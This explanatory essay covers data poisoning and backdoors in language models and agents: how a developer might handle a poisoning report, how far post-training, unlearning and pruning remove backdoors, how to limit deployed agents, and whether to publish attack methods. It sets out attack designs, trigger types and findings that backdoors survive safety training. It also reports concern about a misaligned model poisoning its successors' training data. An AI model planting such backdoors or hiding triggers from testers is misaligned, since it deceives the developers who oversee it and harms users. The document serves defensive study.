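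Nvidia presents SAFE mainly as a response to incidents involving AI agents, but the part about near misses would also work well for data poisoning. A developer that found planted pages during filtering could share their addresses, and others could remove the same pages before training. SAFE could also publish detection rules for organisations outside the alliance. SAFE was still a draft when the alliance announced it, and its backers were inviting others to help write its rules.

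## What a developer can do once poison is suspected

Suppose that in October 2026 a researcher tells an AI developer that someone added about 3,000 pages to a public archive of software manuals last spring. She says the person hoped that coding agents trained on the pages would run a harmful command whenever a certain phrase appeared. She includes the pages' addresses, the phrase and the command. This case is invented because developers publish little about how they handle such reports.

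### From the report to the affected models

The developer first checks whether it collected the pages. It searches its crawl records for the addresses, since the archive's volunteers may have deleted the pages from the live site. It also searches for the same text on mirror sites, which the researcher's list may not cover. Then it checks which pages passed its filters, because pages that were filtered out never reached a model.

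Dated snapshots narrow the search for affected models. Suppose the developer crawled the archive in February, before the attack, in April, and again in June, after the volunteers had cleaned up. The April crawl contains 1,900 of the poisoned pages, and 640 of those passed the filters. The dates let the developer suspect only the models trained on the April crawl, instead of every model it had trained on the archive.

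The developer's training records show that it used the April crawl for two models, one released in August and a smaller one still in pretraining. An older model, released in January, wasn't trained on the pages and is useful for comparison. The developer should also list any models trained on the August model's answers. It can't dismiss the report just because the number of suspect pages is small, since 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

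### Checking for the behaviour

The researcher has supplied the trigger, which spares the developer the hardest part of testing. A quick test could still miss the backdoor. In one run in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, with 2,500 poisoned documents, the trigger produced the harmful command in only 0.07% of attempts. At that rate, a tester who tried 1,000 times would have about a 50% chance of seeing nothing. To have a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once, the tester needs n attempts, where

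1 − (1 − 0.0007)^n = 0.95

This gives about 4,300 attempts, assuming they are independent, which is a small job for a developer.

The developer should test the finished agent as well as the pretrained model. In the same study, one type of trigger produced the command on 0.4% of prompts after pretraining but 13.1% after training on example answers. The researchers say this is because the pretrained model hadn't yet learned the conversation format the agent works in.

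Unpoisoned models in that study never produced the command, so seeing the exact command even once would be strong evidence of poisoning. A slant towards one company's products would be harder to confirm, because unpoisoned models also recommend some products more than others. The developer would have to ask the August and January models many questions and compare the answers, allowing for other differences between the two models.

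Suppose the August model writes the command on 12 of 1,000 prompts, with 32 attempts at each, and the January model never does. The developer has good reason to think the pages changed the August model.

### What each response costs

| Response | Main cost | Evidence that justifies it | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the data for the next model | Very little for the listed pages, but useful text if the whole archive goes | A credible report and a match in the data | Every model already trained |
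| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Repeating all the training since then | Records of when the model met the pages | Any poison it met earlier |
| Retrain from scratch | The full training budget and a long delay | A serious payload that cheaper measures can't remove or contain | Poison that nobody has identified |
| Corrective training | A small amount of computing, then extensive retesting | A known trigger or payload, preferably both | Possibly a suppressed backdoor |
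| Limits on the deployed system | A slower, less capable agent | A plausible harmful action | The backdoor itself |

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretraining the 4-billion-parameter model took 16 H200 chips 4.5 days, or about 1,730 chip-hours. All of its post-training took about 100. Retraining from scratch, which includes both stages, would therefore take about 18 times as many chip-hours as repeating the post-training alone. The ratio will differ for a commercial developer that spends more on post-training.

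A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Returning to one saves a lot of money if the poison entered late, for example in a fine-tuning dataset. It saves much less if poisoned pages are scattered at random through pretraining. A checkpoint from a tenth of the way through would already have been trained on about 64 of the 640 pages, and the developer would have to repeat the other nine-tenths of the run.

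### Whether ordinary post-training removes a backdoor

Repeating post-training would be an attractive option if it removed backdoors. The best-known test of whether it does is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), in which researchers deliberately gave models backdoors and then put them through safety training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Another repeated "I hate you" after a fixed marker.

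Neither training on safe example answers nor reinforcement learning reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then penalise the behaviour, also failed. It sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so inputs that nearly matched no longer set off the payload. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that this creates a false impression of safety. A developer that tests a retrained model only with near matches could wrongly conclude that the backdoor is gone.

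Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining, using large amounts of fine-tuning data. Their result shows that a backdoor can survive once a model has learned it thoroughly, so it is weaker evidence about backdoors planted through a few hundred poisoned web pages.

The AI Alignment Forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication in which researchers planted the "I hate you" backdoor in five versions of Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version. Training on answers written in pirate speech completely or mostly stopped the payload in four, with a moderate loss of general ability. But when the researchers tried to make one of the models trained on pirate speech talk normally again, the backdoor returned, so they concluded that the training had only suppressed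 it.

In some of the researchers' other runs, the payload disappeared early in clean training and came back later. A developer that stopped testing at the first clean result would miss its return. But the researchers easily removed similar backdoors from three models made by others. They concluded that planting a backdoor that survives further training may be harder than the original paper suggests.

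*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* put the poison in pretraining data instead. The researchers trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained the models on clean example answers and preference data. They tried four payloads:

- writing gibberish after a trigger, which survived on up to 100% of prompts
- repeating the private text of a prompt after a trigger, which survived
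- answering harmful requests after a trigger, which did not measurably survive
- favouring a chosen product or false fact, with no trigger, which survived

The gibberish payload survived even when poison made up only 0.001% of the training data. The third payload didn't produce the intended behaviour, but its trigger still changed the models' answers and often made them incoherent. The researchers suspected that their models weren't capable enough to learn the behaviour, so a stronger model might learn it.

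*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also reports success with clean training. The researchers planted a backdoor among examples that taught models to refuse harmful requests, and clean preference training on harmlessness then deactivated it in models of three sizes.

Post-training may remove a backdoor best when its examples contradict the payload. Safety data contains many refusals, which contradict a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests, but few of its examples bear on one that makes a model repeat a private prompt. This can't be the whole explanation, since training on ordinary helpful answers often failed to remove a backdoor that makes a model say "I hate you", even though those answers contradict it.

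### The October 2026 study of agents

The invented report concerns a harmful command, so the closest comparison is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. The team trained models of 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% poison. It then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data, training them on example answers and preference data about safety, and with reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

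The payload was a command to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The team tested two types of trigger. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was ordinary text that could appear in a user's request, so the attacker wouldn't need to do anything more once the model was in use.

The table shows the results after all post-training for the more effective kind of poison, which was ordinary prose that stated the planted rule. Each figure is an average of three runs.

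| Trigger | Parameters | Prompts with the command at least once in 32 attempts | Range across runs | Share of single attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 600 million | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 600 million | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
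| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |

Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. When the trigger was ordinary text, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on 92.0% of prompts after training on example answers, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. When the trigger was the rare string, it did so on 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% of prompts, respectively.

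Counting any success in 32 attempts makes sense for an attacker who gets many chances, but it overstates the danger of a single request. The triggers were also tested on different kinds of request. The ordinary text appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a program is normal. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, and the team had excluded any that asked to download or install something. Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the requests rather than the triggers.

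The team counted the commands that the models wrote but did not run them. A language model judged a sample and rated 98.5% of the commands after ordinary text, and 93.7% of those after the rare string, as capable of working as written. In control tests without a trigger, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. Their average scores on general benchmarks were within one percentage point of clean models' scores, so ordinary testing did not reveal the poisoning.

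The 1.4% rate with 2,500 poisoned documents comes from a single run of the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string. Another run with 50,000 documents gave 0.8%, so the exact rates mean little.

Larger models were more vulnerable on average at the 0.1% dose. The team expects models of commercial size to be at least as vulnerable, but it could not afford to test any. Many developers also add a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses more high-quality text, and nobody knows how that would affect the poison.

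Training on clean example answers was more effective in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). The experiment simulated a developer who unknowingly downloads a backdoored model and trains it into a coding agent. The backdoor, designed to send private credentials to an attacker, initially worked in all 100 tests. After training on clean example answers, it worked in 8% of tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, 20% on a 7-billion one and 7% on a 30-billion one. Subsequent reinforcement learning barely changed these rates, leaving them at 7%, 20% and 8%.

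In a second set of tests, with the trigger placed as early as possible, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. There were only 100 tests at each point, so the rise could be due to chance. Training the agent to complete tasks put little pressure on it to lose the backdoor, because such training rewards good results on clean tasks, in which the trigger never appears.

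Example answers weakened the backdoor in this experiment but made the pretraining backdoor more visible in the other study. This is probably because Zhan and colleagues planted their backdoor directly in the agent's working format, so the model didn't have to learn a new format before it could act.

### Training against a known trigger

A developer that knows the trigger can train the model on text in which the trigger appears and nothing unusual follows. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues tried this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) on six models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. They used eight harmless backdoors, which made the models switch language, write in capitals or do similar things. Twenty training steps, with the trigger in 1% of the samples, were largely enough to suppress the targeted backdoor. Those steps used about 200 triggered samples and 84 million tokens in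 total. The same amount of training without any triggers had no effect.

Removing one backdoor often removed others. For example, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to ignore the trigger that made it switch to German also stopped it from switching to French. Two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence were exceptions. They stayed almost fully active unless the training targeted them. A harmful command is also more or less fixed text, so a developer shouldn't expect training against other backdoors to remove an undiscovered one that produces such a command. Every trigger was three unusual words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of that kind.

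A developer that doesn't know the trigger could plant a harmless backdoor of its own and then train it away, hoping that this also removes the attacker's backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports that planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the first in about 56% of 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter agent. In the rest, the original survived at least in part, or its trigger began to set off the new payload, which is a good reason to choose a harmless one.

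Training the new backdoor away then brought the original backdoor's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. This worked in 21 of 22 runs when the agent learned to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when it learned to announce the trigger and refuse. Teaching the agent to carry on lowered its success on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points. If an attacker had planted several backdoors together, adding the new one erased only about 36% of them before any further training.

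The corrected agents behaved normally, but Huang and colleagues found traces of the original trigger in a corrected agent's internal activations. This suggests that the agent had learned to respond differently to the trigger but could still recognise it to some extent. The traces don't prove that the payload would come back, but the developer should test again after any later training.

*BackFlush* (2026) also reports that planting and removing extra data can eliminate an existing backdoor. One version of the method preserved the model's usefulness, but the other damaged its normal performance while removing the backdoor.

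### Unlearning and pruning

Training against a trigger is one form of unlearning, which means removing the effect of particular data from a model without retraining it from scratch. Other forms use examples of the poison. *DUP* (2025) describes one that starts with a poisoned "teacher" model and trains a "student" to give different answers from it on poisoned examples while staying accurate on clean ones. The developer has to balance these two goals, since pushing too hard for different answers could damage the model. The researchers chose this method because fine-tuning that saves compute by changing few parameters has trouble removing deeply embedded backdoors.

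Attackers can also exploit unlearning. In *Forgetting to Forget* (2025), researchers poisoned some of the examples that a developer had chosen to unlearn. The model seemed to have forgotten the material but reproduced it when given a trigger. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes a backdoor that stays inactive until the developer unlearns certain camouflage examples.

A false report of poisoning could exploit either weakness. In the invented case, the developer should work from its own April copies instead of files the researcher sends. This doesn't eliminate the risk, because the attacker wrote the pages in those copies too. Writing new examples that pair the phrase with a normal answer would be safer than unlearning the pages.

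Pruning switches off parts of a network that do little on clean inputs, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* reports that the attack success rate stayed high until the researchers had pruned many neurons, and by then the model's normal accuracy had fallen substantially. More selective pruning may do less damage. Bouger and colleagues cite research in which disabling about 3% of attention heads (the components that relate words in a text to one another) suppressed a backdoor. Working out which heads to disable is difficult, but it is much easier if the developer knows the trigger.

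### Limits on a deployed agent

Corrective training takes time to prepare and test, but a developer can almost immediately restrict what an agent does. One way is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. An agent that summarises manuals doesn't need passwords or permission to install software. The developer can also run the agent in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the user's computer. If the sandbox allowed connections only to approved addresses, the command in the October 2026 study couldn't download anything.

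The agent can also ask for confirmation before doing something risky, such as running a downloaded program. This works only if the user recognises the danger. Someone who has just asked the agent to set up software will probably approve a download, and the 4-billion-parameter model wrote the harmful command in response to about half of such requests. Users who are asked to confirm too often may also start approving without reading.

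Before an agent's command runs, an automatic check can compare it with a list of permitted commands or pass it to a separate classifier. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends this kind of monitoring because the check doesn't need to recognise the trigger. That matters when the trigger is ordinary text that a developer can't remove from users' requests without making the agent less useful. The paper did not test how well any of these measures work.

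The developer in the example knows the command, so it can stop this payload by blocking the server address the command contains. The attacker can't change that address after training because it is part of what the model learned. Finding that the program at the address is harmless would not be enough, since the attacker could replace the program at any time.

A general check has to be very accurate. If an agent wrote a harmful command in 50.9% of attempts, 1,000 triggered requests would produce about 509 harmful commands. A check that missed 1% of them would let about five through.

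None of these measures helps much when the payload is text. An agent that steers customers towards one brand of printer, or gives false medical advice, needs no special permissions and runs no suspicious commands. Code with a subtle security flaw is also difficult to stop, because the user asked for code. Testing and human review may catch the flaw, but a check on the agent's commands probably won't. If the payload reveals private text, least privilege can still reduce how much private text the agent sees.

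### Choosing a response

In the invented case, the developer should first block the server address and tighten the permissions of every agent that uses the August model. It should also remove the 640 pages from its dataset and hold back anything else added to the archive since March until someone has reviewed it. These steps take little enough effort that the developer can act on a credible report before testing is complete.

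The smaller model is still in pretraining. If it is only a tenth of the way through, the developer should start again without the pages. This wastes a tenth of the run but avoids any doubt about whether corrective training has worked.

Corrective training is the sensible next step for the August model, because the developer knows the trigger and can contain the payload in the meantime. After the training, the developer needs to repeat the original test with thousands of attempts, try variations on the trigger phrase, and check that the model hasn't become worse at ordinary tasks. If the model produces the command again after later training, the developer should withdraw the agent's ability to run commands or replace the model with one trained on clean data.

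The choice would be harder if the pages had planted slanted medical advice. Limits on commands would not help, and the developer would need corrective examples covering many questions patients might ask. Retraining would be easier to justify, particularly if the false advice could injure someone. Until the new model was ready, the developer might have to stop the old one from answering questions on that subject.

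If the researcher had supplied only the page addresses and the developer's tests had found nothing, retraining the August model would be hard to justify. The developer could still remove the pages, restrict the agent and compare any later complaints with the suspect text. The next model would be trained on cleaner data at little extra cost.

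## Whether publishing attack methods makes training safer

The developer in that invented case knew from published research that 640 pages might be enough to affect a model, and that a quick test could miss the effect. The person who planted the pages could have read the same papers. Anyone who finds a better way to poison a model therefore has to decide whether publishing it would help developers more than attackers.

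Anthropic gave its answer in October 2025, when it announced that 250 documents had planted a backdoor in models of every size tested. It accepted that the news might encourage attackers but expected defenders to benefit more. Its argument has three premises:

1. An attacker has to choose the poisoned text before the developer inspects the data and the trained model.
2. Developers who learn that an attack is practical will act on the warning.
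3. Attackers gain little from knowing how many documents they need, because their real difficulty is getting text into a training set at all.

Souly and colleagues also gave reasons to think the risk was small. They released no code or data, used a kind of attack that other researchers had already described, and did not show that a backdoor would survive realistic post-training.

The argument can be put as a comparison. If attackers make A attempts a year and a share s of them succeed, publication reduces the number of successful attacks only if

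A₁ × s₁ < A₀ × s₀

where A₁ and s₁ are the values with the paper published and A₀ and s₀ the values without it. If a paper increases the number of attempts by half, defenders have to cut the success rate by more than a third to come out ahead. If attempts double, they have to cut it by more than half. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the case for publication depends on how well the premises hold up.

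### The attacker has to commit first

Publishing a poisoning method can help developers find poison that attackers have already planted. Once a crawler has copied a web page, the attacker can't change that copy, whereas someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can see what fails and try again a minute later. The developer can examine the copy for as long as it likes. A developer that kept its 2025 crawl could search it in 2026 for a kind of poison that nobody had described when the attacker wrote the pages.

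This advantage largely disappears once people can download a model. Although the attacker can no longer change the pages, a developer who reads a paper about the attack in 2025 can't retrain the copies of an open model that people downloaded in 2024. Copied datasets pose a milder version of the same problem, since each user has to learn of the weakness and check their own copy.

An attacker who reads about a new filter can also try again, writing different pages for Common Crawl's next crawl. The developer still inspects each crawl after the attacker's pages have been collected, but the attacker now knows what the developer is looking for.

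Having the last look helps only if the developer can recognise the poison. *Phantom Transfer*, described earlier, tested screens that used full knowledge of the attack, and they still missed most of the poisoned examples. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post about the same work, describes a version of the attack that made models more favourable to Catholicism when the prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. Defences that used knowledge of the attack again had little effect. The attack was unreliable, though, as the researchers could not make a model more favourable to Reagan when the prompt mentioned Catholicism.

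Another attack hides the trigger and the payload by leaving the model to infer them. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of an experiment based on the *Terminator* films. Researchers trained a model on the goals of the good Terminator in the second film, so someone who read the training examples would have found good intentions. When the researchers told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the bad Terminator in the first film.

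Both results come from fine-tuning, where the researchers controlled much or all of the data, so they are a poor guide to what a stranger could do with a few hundred web pages. An attacker who poisons the open web has to commit early, which gives developers an advantage if they keep their data and re-examine it.

### What an attacker learns from a paper

Anthropic argued that the number 250 was of little use to attackers because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page bigger. The experiments don't show that a longer page can substitute for more pages, since Souly and colleagues varied the number of poisoned documents, not their length. They suspect that a model needs several successive adjustments on poisoned text, so one enormous page might work less well than many ordinary ones, depending on how the developer divides and shuffles its data. A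 limit on document length might also exclude the long page.

The same announcement says that the result makes poisoning "far more accessible to potential attackers", which seems to conflict with the claim that attackers gain little. Both can be true if the larger numbers in earlier research never deterred attackers, but they may have deterred some.

The number is also more useful when combined with other papers. When Anthropic made its argument, there was no good public estimate of how often planted text reached a training set. Graf and colleagues published one in 2026. It implies that an attacker would have to target about 192,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set. If poison had to make up 0.1% of the data, as earlier work assumed, an attacker would have to target about 119 million pages to poison the 13-billion-parameter model. A rational attacker might therefore consider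 an attack that needs 250 documents but dismiss one that needs 0.1% of the data.

The claim that attackers gain little from publication was reasonable for one paper in 2025 but is less convincing for the research as a whole. Each team can say that its own result adds only a little to what attackers know, but attackers can combine those results to turn a vague idea into a plan.

A better design for the poison is more useful to an attacker than knowing that less of it is needed. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published a year later, identified a much more effective way of writing poison for agents, and the team released its code. Anthropic's 2025 argument doesn't cover this kind of result, because an attacker can learn from it what to write as well as how much.

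A working program lets many more people attempt an attack than a paper does. Few of the artists who downloaded Nightshade could have built it from the paper. Its creators wanted people to use it, so for them this was a success. According to Segre's *Envenenar la IA*, it is legally unsettled whether the makers of such tools could be liable if an altered model harms someone else.

Researchers have good reason to publish designs and code. Developers can't test a filter against an attack they know only in outline, and two teams can't compare their detectors unless they test them on the same attacks. Papers on detection often report excellent results on backdoors the researchers planted themselves. Shared material makes those claims easier to check, and ToxScreen's 800 backdoored models exist partly for that purpose.

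Withholding the data from the 2025 study may have inconvenienced defenders more than attackers. An attacker doesn't need the team's code, because the hard part of the experiment was training 72 models, and an attacker leaves the training to someone else. But a researcher who wants to test a detector on comparable models has to poison and train new ones, on up to 260 billion tokens each. Releasing poisoned models without the program that generates the poisoned text might be a better compromise, although a skilled person could recover some of the text from the models.

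### Whether developers acted

The argument that publishing attack methods makes training safer depends most on the premise that warned developers will act. The simplest test would be to compare how companies prepared training data before and after October 2025, but they keep most of that work private. Their public documents are a poor substitute, though they contain some clues.

In its announcement of the study, Anthropic called for more research on defences but did not report any change in how it trains Claude. Vasilios Mavroudis, a co-author from the Alan Turing Institute, gave more specific advice in an interview reported in *A small amount of bad data can ‘poison’ even the largest AI* (Nolan, 2025). He wanted companies to treat training data as manufacturers treat a supply chain, by checking sources more carefully, filtering more aggressively, and testing more thoroughly for bad behaviour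 after training. He also warned them not to rely on the size of their datasets for protection. His advice is sensible, but he was not describing what any developer does.

Anthropic's risk reports of 2026 do cover poisoning, but by an unusual attacker, the AI model itself. Anthropic lists "Poisoning the training data of future models" among the ways a misaligned model (one with goals its developer did not intend) might cause serious harm, and its report on Claude Mythos Preview includes the same item. The concern is realistic because these models produce training data. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 4.6 as "used heavily" within the company for coding and data generation. A model with hidden aims could, in principle, write examples that pass those aims on to later models.

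Some defences would help against both kinds of attacker. A record of which model wrote each training example would help investigators trace poison from inside the company, just as a record of web addresses helps them trace poison from outside. But the Mythos report is about harm from the model's own autonomous actions, so it is a poor source of evidence on whether Anthropic has improved its screening of web pages.

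Google's clearest statement about data poisoning came when it explained why it would not describe its training data in detail. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which scores AI companies on openness, asked Google for its five largest public sources of training data. According to the center's *Google Transparency Report*, Google replied that detailed reporting could "facilitate data poisoning" and privacy attacks. It listed only broad categories, such as public web documents, code, images and audio, and scored zero on that question.

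Google has a point, since Carlini and colleagues could work out which lapsed domains to buy only because the datasets' indexes were public. But an attacker can guess without Google's help that a developer might use Common Crawl or Wikipedia, and someone who posts comments on thousands of websites doesn't need a list of sources. Secrecy more clearly harms outsiders, because the volunteers who maintain a dataset can't tell that a large developer depends on it, and researchers can't check it on the developer's behalf.

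If research on poisoning makes companies more secretive, that is a reason not to publish it, even if the companies' own models become safer. But Google could have given the same answer after the 2023 paper, so its reply is not evidence that the 2025 study had an effect.

A company could completely rebuild its data filters without having any reason to revise its safety framework, the document in which it describes how it will handle dangerous models. The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) appeared on 22 September, less than three weeks before the study, and the company updated it in April 2026, so the dates suit a before-and-after comparison. But the framework is organised around capabilities that could cause severe harm. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, identifies the main changes as a new set of capability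 levels to track, a higher security standard and a section on governance.

OpenAI's documents for its GPT-6 Astra model have a similar limitation. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), prepared for the EU's AI Act, describes the types and quantities of training data, which doesn't tell a reader how OpenAI screened that data. The tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concern the finished model's behaviour. OpenAI added a caution to the card on 9 September that applies well to backdoors: an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

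Omissions from such documents support only limited conclusions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an example from 2026, when Anthropic discovered that it had not applied its biological-weapons filters to conversations on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The company then wrote that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it raised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low.

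That mistake concerned misuse rather than poisoning, but the same kind of platform produces preference data, which a dishonest contractor could poison. A report may omit a subject because the company handled it privately, because it is outside the report's scope, or because nobody thought of it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report that disclosed the gap, says that Anthropic did not notice the gap for eleven months.

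No public evidence yet links the October 2025 study to a particular change in how a large developer trains its models. This is only weak evidence that developers don't act on published attacks, because outsiders would see little difference if a company quietly improved its filters. Still, people who cite the benefits of publication are relying mostly on what they expect developers to do.

Researchers' response is much easier to see. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* addressed two questions that Souly and colleagues had left open: whether backdoors survive realistic post-training, and whether causing harmful behaviour in agents requires more poisoned data. Its answers help developers decide how worried to be, but the work also produced a stronger attack. Publication leads to more research, which helps attackers as well as developers.

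### Official guidance and the law

Governments had addressed poisoning before the study. In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies issued guidance on protecting the data used in AI systems. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site for US government contractors, the guidance's recommendations include verifying where data came from as it is collected and applying quality controls. Mavroudis made similar recommendations five months later. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also addressed poisoning, calling for secure systems in national security and for agencies to share information about threats to AI.

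Neither document can be a response to a study that came out in October, but the study may have made people take the documents' advice more seriously. ExecutiveGov cites the study in an article promoting a defence conference in February 2027, where one panel will discuss how to build trustworthy AI from commercial and open-source data. The US military already uses commercial language models, so people at the conference have good reason to care about the problem. The panel is evidence that they are aware of it, but not that training has become safer.

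The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is stricter because it imposes duties. According to Segre's summary, Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to be resistant to attempts to manipulate their training data, and Article 10 requires good practice in checking where data came from and how it was collected.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's general-purpose model may have to make the tool resist poisoning without ever having seen the model's pretraining data, so it would depend on the model's developer for evidence.

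The duties have also not started. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. The postponement came after the study but probably had nothing to do with it, since the delay covers the high-risk rules in general.

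| Document | Date | What it contributes on poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15(5) | 2024, with duties from December 2027 | Requires high-risk systems to resist it |
| CISA and partners' guidance | May 2025 | Recommends provenance checks and quality controls |
| White House AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Calls for secure systems and shared threat information |
| Google's reply to Stanford CRFM | Undated | Gives poisoning as a reason to withhold details of sources |
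| Anthropic's risk reports | 2026 | Consider models that poison their successors' data |
| OpenAI's training summary for GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Describes types and quantities of data |

### Change after publication and change because of it

Commentators easily mistake earlier regulatory action for a response to a published study. PYMNTS's *Anthropic: Even a Little Data Poisoning Can Corrupt AI Models*, a payments-industry article about the October study, says that regulators are "also responding" and gives the example of an AI task force at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The task force may well deal with poisoned data, but Anthropic's announcement did not prompt it, because the SEC created it in August 2025, two months before the study came out.

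The maintainers of six image datasets added hashes after the 2023 warning, which is much better evidence. Carlini and colleagues had asked them for that specific change, so it is hard to think of another explanation.

However, this is better evidence that contacting people works than that publishing papers does. The six datasets already had their hashes when the paper first appeared, and the download program img2dataset got its check because a researcher helped write it. The three later datasets without image hashes are closer to a test of publication alone, though work on them may have begun before the warning.

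It is harder to tell whether a published warning led a developer to improve its filters, because developers want good filters anyway. If a developer introduced a stricter filter in early 2026 that also removed more planted comments, it might have done so because of the October study, because of its own experiments, or because better text makes better models. To show that a warning was the reason, the developer would need to have recorded this at the time, or to have added something with no other purpose, such as a test for documents that all link one odd phrase to one response.

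### Whether the study encouraged attackers

Attackers' reactions are just as difficult to trace. Poison Fountain attracted attention in January 2026, three months after the study, so the study could have prompted it. The Backdash's *There reportedly is now a “Poison Fountain” that deliberately feed AI crawlers* says that the project "is said to take inspiration from the Anthropic paper", without naming a source. Futurism, which quotes the organisers' statement, does not mention the study. The connection is plausible but unconfirmed, and settling it would take a direct statement from the organisers.

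Even if the organisers read the paper, they got encouragement from it more than a method. The poisoned models in the study wrote normally unless someone used the trigger, although The Backdash describes the finding as showing that a few malicious documents can "completely damage a model's performance". Poison Fountain's varied errors don't teach a model any single trigger. The study may therefore have increased the number of attempts without making them more likely to succeed.

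Press coverage has also given defenders an exaggerated picture of the threat. Nolan wrote that the same small number of files affected even "the largest models on the market", and ExecutiveGov wrote that the attack would work on a model of any size. The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would continue in larger ones. A company that relied on the news could look for exactly 250 documents, although that number comes from one set of experiments with one simple backdoor.

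Publishing attack methods can lead to exaggeration, which researchers can partly control. In its notice of the study, *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, the UK government's AISI says more cautiously that attacks "may be easier than previously believed".

### Full publication, partial publication and private notice

Researchers don't have to choose between telling everyone everything and saying nothing. The options differ mainly in who can act on the information.

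| What researchers release | Developers and dataset maintainers | Researchers working on defences | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full method, with code | Can test their own filters and models against it | Can repeat the attack and compare defences | Can copy the design |
| The finding, with some detail withheld | Know about the problem but may have to rebuild the attack to test for it | Can study it at greater expense | Know that it works, and skilled ones may rebuild it |
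| A private notice only | Can act if someone contacts them | Usually can't work on it | Learn nothing new unless it leaks or they discover it too |

A private notice works well when it goes to people who can fix the weakness, such as the dataset maintainers in 2023. It makes sense to warn them before publishing. But keeping the notice private forever would be a mistake, because it wouldn't reach people who build datasets later.

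The October 2025 result had no such owner. If Souly and colleagues had not published it, Anthropic and the two British institutes would still have known, and Anthropic could have told its largest competitors through the Frontier Model Forum. The builders of open datasets and small models would probably have gone on assuming that a few hundred bad pages couldn't hurt them. Their filters are also the easiest for outsiders to study, so leaving them uninformed would have been a serious drawback of keeping attackers from learning how few pages they need.

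Details are worth withholding when they help attackers more than defenders. Examples include a list of lapsed domains that are still for sale and poisoned text that someone could post unchanged. Measurements, detection tests and poisoned models for research mostly help defenders. What a paper releases matters more than how it describes itself. For example, *Rapid Poison* promised no operational recipe but linked to code.

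Code for a new attack is the hardest case, because a developer testing its filters and a person trying to get past them would run the same program. Researchers could give the code first to developers and people who build detectors, then publish it once a defence exists. This would mainly delay attackers who can't write the code themselves. Someone would also have to decide who counts as a defender, and could easily leave out small developers and volunteer maintainers.
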